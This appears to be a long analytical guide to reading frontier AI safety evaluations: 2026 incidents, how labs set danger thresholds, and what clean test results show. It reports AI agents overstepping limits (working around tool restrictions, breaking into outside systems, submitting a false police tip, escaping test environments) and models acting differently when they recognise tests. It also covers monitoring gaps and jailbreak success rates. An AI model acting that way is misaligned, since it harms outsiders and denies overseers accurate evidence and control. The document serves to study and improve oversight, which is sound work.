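Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the model's weights and paused some training. It isolated its test systems more strictly and began to require automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop and ask for help when a task seems broken or impossible.

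### Claude on real websites

The cases Anthropic reported in October 2026 did much less damage, but they are in some ways harder to cover in a test plan. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the incidents during cybersecurity tests that it reported in July and September.

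On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The tip had been labelled as spam and had never reached the police, who then found it in the site's records. They responded that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

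No test of dangerous capabilities would have predicted this, because a model far below every threshold for weapons and hacking can still fill in a form. Google and Anthropic could fairly reply that their frameworks are about severe harm, and a false tip that ends up in a spam folder is not severe. The incident doesn't refute a claim about catastrophic risk, but it shows how little we can infer from such a claim about other kinds of harm.

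The tendency behind these cases may matter more than the damage they did. Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI similarly reports that the agents in its own incident rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. This tendency produced minor intrusions by Claude, but it contributed to a break-in at another company when OpenAI's agents, which were highly skilled at hacking, could work together. A propensity that seems minor in a weak model therefore deserves its own row before more capable models arrive.

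### When the tests cause the harm

Both labs' tests harmed outsiders, partly because testing a model's full abilities well means giving it powerful tools and removing safeguards. A model that escapes under those conditions can do more damage than the version customers use. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, which the tests had left out, could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

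That result supports OpenAI's view that its released products are much safer than the models in the incident. It also means that a safety claim about a product doesn't automatically apply to the same model inside the lab, where its safety needs separate evidence.

Labs can make tests safer by restricting them, but the tests may then cover less. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent another false tip from a test. But a copy of a website can't reproduce everything Claude will encounter on the live web, so the tests will be less like real use. Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro had a similar small gap because Google left out two RE-Bench tasks that need the internet.

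Live monitoring may let a lab keep using more realistic tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated filter that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It will help less if it can't detect unfamiliar kinds of escape.

### What monitoring after release can add

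Monitoring after release is the usual way to address gaps in a test plan, largely because there are so many real users. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions has only about a 1% chance of showing it. With a million sessions a day, it will happen about ten times a day. Monitoring can therefore provide evidence on cases the lab left untested and reveal risks missing from its plan.

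It does so only after the model has acted, and sometimes long after. The Philadelphia case happened during Anthropic's own testing, on a task Anthropic had chosen, yet the police heard nothing for more than two months. There is little reason to expect faster detection when customers use the model, since their activities are far more numerous and varied.

Labs also have to search the right records, and any count of incidents they find is a minimum. When Anthropic looked for break-ins during cybersecurity tests, it scanned about 141,000 records of sessions that it believed had involved internet access, and found three incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this review missed a separate batch of records. A wider search found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system.

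Some harm leaves no record that a lab would recognise. A person might ask a model innocent-looking chemistry questions and use the answers to hurt someone months later. The lab would have the conversation but no sign of the harm. If someone has stolen a model's weights and runs it on their own computers, the lab won't have the conversation either. A lack of reported incidents is therefore better evidence that a model hasn't caused harms that victims quickly notice, such as a break-in, than that it hasn't caused slow or private ones.

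Even when a trace exists, the lab may not tell the public about it. In September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective showed that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, a kind of record that many websites don't keep. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

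OpenAI is more optimistic about monitoring in its analysis of the Hugging Face incident. It had already built monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run them on the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, and suggests that monitoring failed largely because it did not cover these tests. But OpenAI improved the system after the incident, specifically to catch this behaviour, so it would probably do less well on new kinds of misbehaviour.

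### Turning incidents into tests

Labs reply that they learn from incidents and use them to improve later tests, and there is good evidence that they do. After the July break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems during a hacking test. Anthropic edited the record of one of its own incidents to give Claude Mythos 5 less reason to think the situation was simulated. The model still attacked, although it recognised that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic published the record so that other researchers could build on it.

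Tests like these have an advantage over invented scenarios, because nobody can object that the situation is unrealistic. In Anthropic's version, the original behaviour could also no longer be excused by saying the model believed the exercise was fictional. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where no one is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Its evidence on severity is also fairly reassuring, because the models stayed focused on the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done.

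But a test based on an incident checks for a failure that has already happened. A lab can fix that exact failure without fixing the tendency behind it, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. Such tests also depend on finding incidents and understanding their causes. The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. METR has also documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

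When a lab releases its next model, readers can check whether the test plan reflects these lessons. After the summer of 2026, a good plan should cover agents that can communicate, tasks with no solution, and models working inside the lab. If these are still missing, the lab may have fixed the system that failed without testing the situation that caused the failure.

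## Check how the danger thresholds were set

A test score is evidence of safety or danger only once someone has decided what score would be worrying. Labs decide this in several steps, starting with a view about how much harm is too much, and only the last step looks like measurement. At each step, a reader can check whether the lab relied on judgement and how much of its reasoning it published.

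### From harm to a test score

Google, for example, starts from the harm it wants to prevent when setting its threshold for CBRN weapons. Its framework distinguishes severe harm from significant harm, but the glossary defines neither, by number of deaths or otherwise. Two people could therefore agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold.

Google then decides what a model would have to do to cause that harm. Its staff write attack scenarios, drawing on published literature, past cases, expert surveys and their own judgement, and estimate the harm in each. Google DeepMind calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, and treats them as a rough guide to which scenarios matter most. Google uses this work to set the CCL, which a model reaches if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift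 to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google measures uplift, the extra ability someone gains from the model, against what the same person could do without generative AI.

Other labs have chosen other comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the biological thresholds of six companies as of May 2025. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available at the time. Amazon's comparison can hide a growing danger. If every new model adds only a little to what is already public, none crosses the threshold, even though attackers can do far more than they could a few years earlier. Using a fixed year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as time passes, and the Frontier Model Forum considers the right choice an open question.

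The alert threshold comes next, and it need not be a score, because it can draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. Finally, testers have to decide which results would count as crossing it. Google's multiple-choice tests cover knowledge that an attacker would need but that isn't enough for an attack, so a low score is somewhat reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether the model has crossed the threshold. The decision then depends on open-ended questions and on experts who try to extract dangerous help from the model. Google describes the final verdict as holistic and led by experts. The Frontier Model Forum also advises labs to combine several kinds of evidence, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination would show that a model has crossed a biological threshold.

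The first steps are even looser for machine learning research. Google DeepMind does not try to estimate the harm in numbers, because the dangers are abstract and have no precedent. It sets the CCLs at the levels where its research as a whole suggests a model would need stronger safeguards. Yet the last step produces an average score to two decimal places, which can make the threshold seem much more exact than it is.

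### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A lab could instead state its limit as a probability and a size of harm, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a risk threshold. It measures what people care about, and the public could see how much danger the lab had decided to accept. But the Forum finds that most frameworks use capability thresholds for biology, because labs can measure capabilities more easily and cannot reliably estimate future risks.

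A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose *n* people a year attempt an attack, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with it, and a successful attack kills *h* people. The model then adds

*n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*

expected deaths a year. With 10 attempts, 100,000 deaths per success, and a chance of success that rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the model adds 200 expected deaths a year. These numbers are invented. If the chance had been 1 in 1,000 to begin with and the model tripled that, it would add 2,000. The model helps attackers by the same factor in both cases, but the harm differs tenfold because of a starting figure that nobody knows well.

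A capability threshold is based only on what the model can do, so applying it doesn't require this calculation. Setting it still requires some estimate of *n*, *p*₀ and *h*, though a less visible one, because otherwise there would be no reason to choose one level of ability over another.

Google's wording has moved from the first kind of threshold towards the second. Until September 2025, its biological CCL described significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increased someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event. It now refers to additional expected harm, as a risk threshold would, but it doesn't plainly describe an ability, and Google has published no figure for the level of risk.

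### Four questions about any threshold

1. Does the lab publish the threshold as a number?
2. Did the lab fix the threshold before it saw the results?
3. Who may change it?
4. What happens when a model crosses it?

A threshold stated in words can still be useful, particularly where the danger has no natural unit. The Frontier Model Forum found that every biological threshold it examined depended on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that developers have to decide for themselves how much help qualifies. If a lab's answer to the first question is no, the other three matter more, because the lab can reinterpret its threshold without visibly changing it.

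### Google's biological threshold in 2025

In August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold. The main evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts, who tried to get the help from the model that an attacker with few resources would need. They then estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but they judged that the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process.

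The following month Google published version 3 of its framework, with new definitions. In November it reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, was below the new alert threshold.

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in the CCL definition | Low-resourced | Low to medium resourced |
| Harm in the CCL definition | Substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
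| Multiple-choice tests | Above the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark shown | Above Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks; no significant change in virology troubleshooting |
| Experts' attempts to get help | Substantial uplift in some stages | Minimal uplift, mostly time saved |
| Alert threshold | Reached | Not reached |
| CCL | Not ruled out at release | Not reached |

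Google DeepMind says its updated framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It used to look mainly at a model's capability in isolation, and now looks at how much harm the model would add. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Flynn, King and Dragan write that Google sharpened its definitions of Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) to identify the critical threats that need the strictest controls.

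This reason is sensible because a model can be very good at answering biology questions without making an attack much more likely. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a threshold based on knowledge alone will raise false alarms. The new definition also covers a wider range of attackers than the old one, which by itself makes it stricter.

However, Google doesn't report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old alert threshold. It may well have, since its benchmark results were at least as good as Deep Think's. Google also doesn't report whether Deep Think would have crossed the new threshold. Without either result, a reader can't separate the effect of the new threshold from that of the new model. The experts' findings don't resolve this. Both groups compared the model they tested with what an attacker could find on the web, so it is odd for a stronger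 model to give less uplift. Perhaps the scenarios or the experts' standards had changed.

The timing leaves a similar doubt. Google published the new definition about two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro, so it wasn't reacting to that model's published results. But it made the change after Deep Think had triggered a warning under the old definition, when it already knew roughly how its models performed. Nothing suggests that Google moved the threshold so that Gemini 3 Pro would pass, and it kept safeguards in place for the new model as a precaution. Still, its published evidence would look much the same if the threshold had simply become easier to stay under.

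Google could remove most of this doubt by publishing results for both models against both thresholds. It did something similar in cybersecurity when it made some of its hacking challenges more realistic, and therefore harder. The Deep Think card reported that the change lowered older models' scores and included those models' results on the revised set.

Outside biology, the rewriting also removed some numbers. Google's earlier CCL for help with cyberattacks required at least a tenfold cost reduction. The newer one requires "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm at severe scale. The earlier CCL for machine learning research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while version 3.1 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The old figures were rough, but an outsider could have argued about whether a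 model had reached them.

### "Cannot rule out"

If its evidence can't rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google DeepMind designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. The decision includes a margin for uncertainty about both the tests and the scenarios.

This rightly puts the burden of proof on Google, which has to show that the danger is absent before it can do without the safeguards. Deep Think was in this position at its release. Google DeepMind added measures to stop the model giving dangerous answers, automated monitoring with human review of suspicious use, and the power to disable abusive accounts. It also wrote an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch.

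The result depends heavily on how sure Google must be before it rules out that a model has reached the CCL, but Google doesn't publish a standard. Readers can't tell whether a 1% chance would be low enough. It's also unclear how Google decides that a model no longer belongs in the category. In November, Google reported that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the CCL, but it didn't specify whether that analysis used the old definition or the new one.

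### Moving the alarm after it sounds

When fast progress makes the safety buffer too small, Google would normally lower the alert threshold so that the warning comes earlier. Under version 3.0 of its framework, if a model crossed the threshold while still far from the Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google DeepMind could respond with more capability assessments.

In version 3.1, Google's response to the same situation "may include updating the alert threshold" if Google judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL. An update made for that reason would almost certainly raise the threshold, since the model has just crossed it.

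Allowing this can be reasonable. If a model crosses the alert threshold and closer study shows that it is nowhere near the CCL, the threshold was set too low. If it stayed there, every later model would cross it too, and people would learn to ignore the alerts. But a higher threshold leaves less room for mistakes, so raising it is safe only if Google is right about where the CCL lies. In the earlier example, with an alert threshold of 80 and a CCL of 100, moving the threshold to 90 would halve the buffer from 20 points to 10.

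The same company also runs the tests, judges how close a model is to the CCL and moves the threshold. It acknowledges in version 3.1 that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A later model card could then truthfully report that a model is below the alert threshold even though it would have reached an earlier one. Readers should therefore check when the threshold last changed and which model prompted the change.

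Crossing a CCL has more definite consequences. Before releasing the model outside the company, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, write a safety case and have it approved. It can then release the model even though it has crossed the CCL. In judging the remaining risk, Google DeepMind may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little danger. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every lab reasons this way, the least careful lab sets the standard for the rest.

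### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

Anthropic has not published a number for CB-2, its threshold for a model that can replace the experts whose scarcity holds back new chemical and biological weapons. Since June 2026, it has judged three successive models to be below the threshold.

Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. CB-2 requires more than significant help to experts, so a model below it can still be dangerous when experts use it. Anthropic later reached a similarly uncertain verdict on Mythos 5.1, in September.

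In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

This doubt is reasonable, because the evidence for CB-2 comes largely from small groups of specialists who rate a model's ideas. MCNAIR pointed out this dependence on labour-intensive evaluations in an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1. The newest automated CB-2 test it could find was an RNA design task that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Expert panels are slow to assemble, and their ratings are hard to compare between models. The panels can probably recognise steady improvement, but a sudden gain is harder to recognise because they would first see it in a finished model, and they can't check a truly new idea for a weapon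 against known answers.

Anthropic adds safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, although it had judged the underlying model to be below CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version released in November also has strong biology safeguards. These precautions reduce the harm that could result if Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be below the threshold. They also make public safety depend less on the threshold and more on the filters and on how carefully Anthropic vets applicants.

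### A laboratory test of the link to harm

All these thresholds assume some connection between what a model scores and what a person can do with it. The best direct evidence on this comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices access to a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

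The participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which supplies to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

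Only 5.2% of people with access to models and 6.6% of those without it finished the core tasks. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). The model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. It also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after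 seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they planned to report.

The trial is weak evidence that models give no uplift. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect on novices, which is still useful because many specialists had expected one. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters and experts, including 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. On average, they forecast that models would raise completion from 12% to 27%.

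The remaining uncertainty matters a great deal for a threshold based on expected harm. In the invented example above, attacks without a model cause 100 expected deaths a year. If the trial's pooled ratio applied to whole attacks, the model would prevent 26 of those deaths at the lower end of the interval, add 42 at a ratio of 1.42, and add 162 at a ratio of 2.62. The trial is the largest of its kind, but its results are consistent with all three cases, and they don't show how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die.

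The study does show how to change a threshold fairly. The researchers had set the success criterion for virus production too high for participants to reasonably reach with the small amounts of material they received. They lowered it to a fifth of the original after the study ended but before they learned which participants had used models, so they couldn't have known which group the change would favour. A lab that revises a danger threshold while looking at its own model's results lacks this safeguard against bias.

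### Whether Google relied on this trial

The novice trial that Google considered for Gemini 3 Pro is almost certainly the one that Hong and colleagues describe. Google attributes the trial to Panoplia Laboratories, with partial funding from the Frontier Model Forum. Parry and colleagues confirm that Panoplia is the former name of Active Site, where most of the researchers on Hong and colleagues' trial work. The Forum also helped to fund that trial, the design matches, and the trial's documents are still on Panoplia's website.

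The trial supports Google's case for recalibrating its threshold. The models used in the trial did very well on biology benchmarks, and OpenAI's o3, one of those models, had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet novices who used these models gained much less in the laboratory than expected from the benchmark scores. A threshold based mainly on those scores would have overstated the danger from novices in mid-2025.

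The trial is weaker support for the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in it. Google nevertheless lists the trial among the results that show no evidence of dangerous uplift from that model. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think may matter most in DNA assembly, where models in the trial often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents. Gemini 3 Pro's most notable gain over Deep Think was on the Cloning Scenarios benchmark, which tests much the same skill, though the improvement may not carry over to the laboratory.

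The participants may also have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. Two in five never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. For work done entirely on a computer, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes experts. A lack of practical skill therefore seems to be a large part of what held back the novices in the laboratory, and better answers to written questions may do little to remedy it.

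The trial is limited as evidence for a testing claim today because its models are old. Most of the work used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and their contemporaries, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. No one has shown that the result would hold for the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

Repeating the trial for every release isn't practical. One of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million and says a team of four spent more than a year preparing it. Labs usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four frontier models came out while this trial was running. The author proposes running trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that labs run on each model still track real ability. If a trial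 found more uplift than the quick tests had suggested, a lab could then tighten its safeguards. This would not work if the lab had already published the model's weights, because it could no longer control how people used them.

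## Work out how much a clean result shows

A clean result shows no sign of the danger the lab was testing for. It may be a long series of trials in which the model never misbehaved, or a score in the safe range on a test of ability. A reader can estimate how much each should count.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a lab gives a model *n* tasks and the model misbehaves in none of them. Call the true chance of misbehaviour on each task *p*. If the tasks are alike and independent of one another, the chance of a completely clean run is

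(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A clean run is possible even if *p* is well above zero, but it becomes less likely as *p* rises. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

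*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If there are no failures in *n* trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a service that handles 100 million similar requests a day.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
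| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

Ten thousand clean trials are consistent with up to 30,000 failures a day. To bring that limit down to one a day, the lab would need 300 million clean trials. These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. Whether the limit is low enough depends on the harm. A company could tolerate 30,000 rude replies a day, but not that many useful answers about making a pathogen.

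The rule also applies to failed attempts at a dangerous task. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 75 attempts at each of Google's 13 whole-attack cyber challenges. For any one challenge, the model's true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 3/75, or 4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The real rate is probably lower, and how far the model got before it failed would be more informative here than the number of failures.

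### When real use differs from the trials

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. This is rarely true of a safety test.

Testers often write a set of situations and then reword each one many times. If they reword 100 situations 100 times each, they have 10,000 prompts. But if the wording doesn't affect the model's behavior, they have effectively run only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%.

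Users also do things that testers didn't think of. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on the evidence behind safety claims, gives the example of a charity whose AI agent can read donors' records and send emails. The agent leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. Someone could claim that no leak occurred in the tests, that the agent passed the evaluation, that it won't leak in use, or that it can't leak. Each claim requires stronger evidence than the one before. The rule of three applies only to further tasks like those the charity tested. To claim that the agent won't leak in use, the charity also needs a reason to think that its tests resemble real work. To claim that it can't leak, the charity needs something other than tests, such as a database permission that stops the agent from reading the records.

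Attackers violate the assumption most, because they look for requests that make a model fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on frontier models, draws its attacks from public competitions and gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For requests about biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

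If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards within about 12 attempts, and past GPT-6.2 Astra's within about 50. Real attackers could need fewer attempts, since they learn from each refusal, or more, if the successful attacks all exploit one weakness that they don't know about. An attacker who gets past the safeguards once would still be far from having a weapon. But an attacker who finds a reliable method can share it, so a rare failure may become common within days.

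For this reason, a model's refusal rate on plainly worded requests is a poor guide to its safety under attack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with a separate test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

### One try or many

A test score is often the share of tasks that a model gets right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that score can leave out. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

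The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant, the five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the score for succeeding at least once exceeded the score for succeeding every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for most danger tests. The difference between the measures still matters for safety.

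A reader needs to know whether the model ever succeeds at a dangerous task in as many tries as an attacker can make, and whether it ever fails to behave safely. A single-try average shows neither, and it makes the model look safer in both cases. For example, a model that solves a dangerous task 10% of the time looks weak on a single try, but it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

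### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

Here, a model passes a capability test if it scores in the safe range. How much a pass shows depends on how often a model that has the capability would pass anyway.

Suppose that, before the test, there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability. A model with the ability passes as safe 30% of the time, because the test misses it. A model without the ability passes 95% of the time and sets off a false alarm in the remaining 5%. Now imagine 1,000 models like this one:

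- 200 have the ability, and 60 of them pass.
- 800 lack it, and 760 of them pass.

Of the 820 models that pass, 60 have the ability, or about 7%. One clean result has therefore lowered the chance from 20% to about 7%. That is a large drop, but 7% is still high for an ability that could contribute to mass casualties.

If the 820 models take a second test with the same error rates and independent errors, 18 of the 60 capable models and 722 of the 760 others pass again. The chance that a model that passed both tests is capable falls to 18/740, or about 2.4%.

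These numbers are invented, and the answer is most sensitive to the miss rate, which is the share of capable models that pass. With the same 20% starting chance, a single pass gives these results:

| Capable models that pass | Chance of the ability after one pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 17.4% |
| 95% | 20% |

In the last row, capable and incapable models pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a model lacks the ability, even though it looks the same as a pass on a useful test. The chance that remains after a pass also depends on the starting chance. If the starting chance were 50%, as it might be for a model much stronger than its predecessors, a pass at the 30% miss rate would leave a 24% chance that the model has the ability.

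The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist made the same point about the system card for Claude 4, without using numbers. If the model were deceptive and misaligned, nostalgebraist asked, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" The writer strongly doubted that Claude 4 was like that, but said very little of this doubt came from evidence in the card.

A lab can estimate a miss rate by testing a model it knows is dangerous. Anthropic has done this for its pre-release audits, which it had cited as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. The estimate is imprecise unless the lab tests many such models. If a lab built ten and its audit caught all ten, the audit's true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as for clean trials. A fault that researchers insert may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident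 in training.

### Running the same tests again

The second pass in the example lowered the chance to 2.4% only because the two tests made unrelated errors. Suppose instead that the first test missed the ability because the testers never gave the model web search. If they repeat the test without web search, the same 60 capable models will pass, and so will the same 760 others. The chance stays at 7%, even after ten reruns.

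Most repeats fall in between. If a capable model that passed once passes again 65% of the time, halfway between 30% and 100%, and an incapable one passes again 97.5% of the time, the second pass lowers the chance that the model is capable to 5%.

The main limit on what a lab gains from repeating one suite of tests is that any blind spot in the suite is present in every round. Rerunning the suite averages out luck, and on a new model it can detect an ability that the old one lacked. But a long record of clean results can make people more confident without giving them much more evidence.

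*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured similar limits in ordinary AI testing, using reruns of a set of 99 programming problems. Across 14 systems, the median improvement in the measurement from even unlimited reruns would be only a factor of 1.34, because much of the uncertainty came from which problems were in the set. For one model, it would be 1.05.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) covers benchmarks in which a language model, the judge, scores the answers. A judge may favour some systems over others. In the paper's formula for the error, the variance from this bias is divided by the number of judges, so adding judges reduces it but adding questions doesn't. On three of the four benchmarks, two judges with 30 questions did better than one judge could with any number of questions. On the fourth, one judge needed 153 questions to match them.

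Neither paper is about dangerous capabilities, but many safety tests also use a fixed set of tasks and an automated grader. A lab that wants a second opinion should therefore change whatever could have made the first test miss something, whether the people, the tools, the grader or the type of task. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used a different type of task from the written benchmarks, and its results on what novices could do were much less alarming.

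OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of methods for judging how models behave: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods should share fewer errors than three similar question sets would. Their errors won't be fully independent, though, because a model good at hiding its behaviour might get past all three methods.

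### Why a dangerous model might pass

Weak elicitation is the most common cause. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations prompted models the way a user would ask a chatbot a question. Such a test can badly underrate a model that works best as an agent, using tools over many steps.

The test task may also be a poor substitute for the ability it is meant to measure. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that evaluations are experiments, so readers should ask what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Batalis points out that naming the capital of Laos from memory is harder than picking it from a list of four cities. A low multiple-choice score is therefore more informative than a high one. Other substitutes aren't simply easier versions of the real task. Batalis gives the example of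 finding errors that testers have added to a laboratory protocol, which takes a different skill from helping someone work out why an experiment failed. A model could do poorly on that test and still be useful to someone whose experiment has failed.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this with tools that read a model's internal activity. It found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test, and letting this influence a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from automated audits. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

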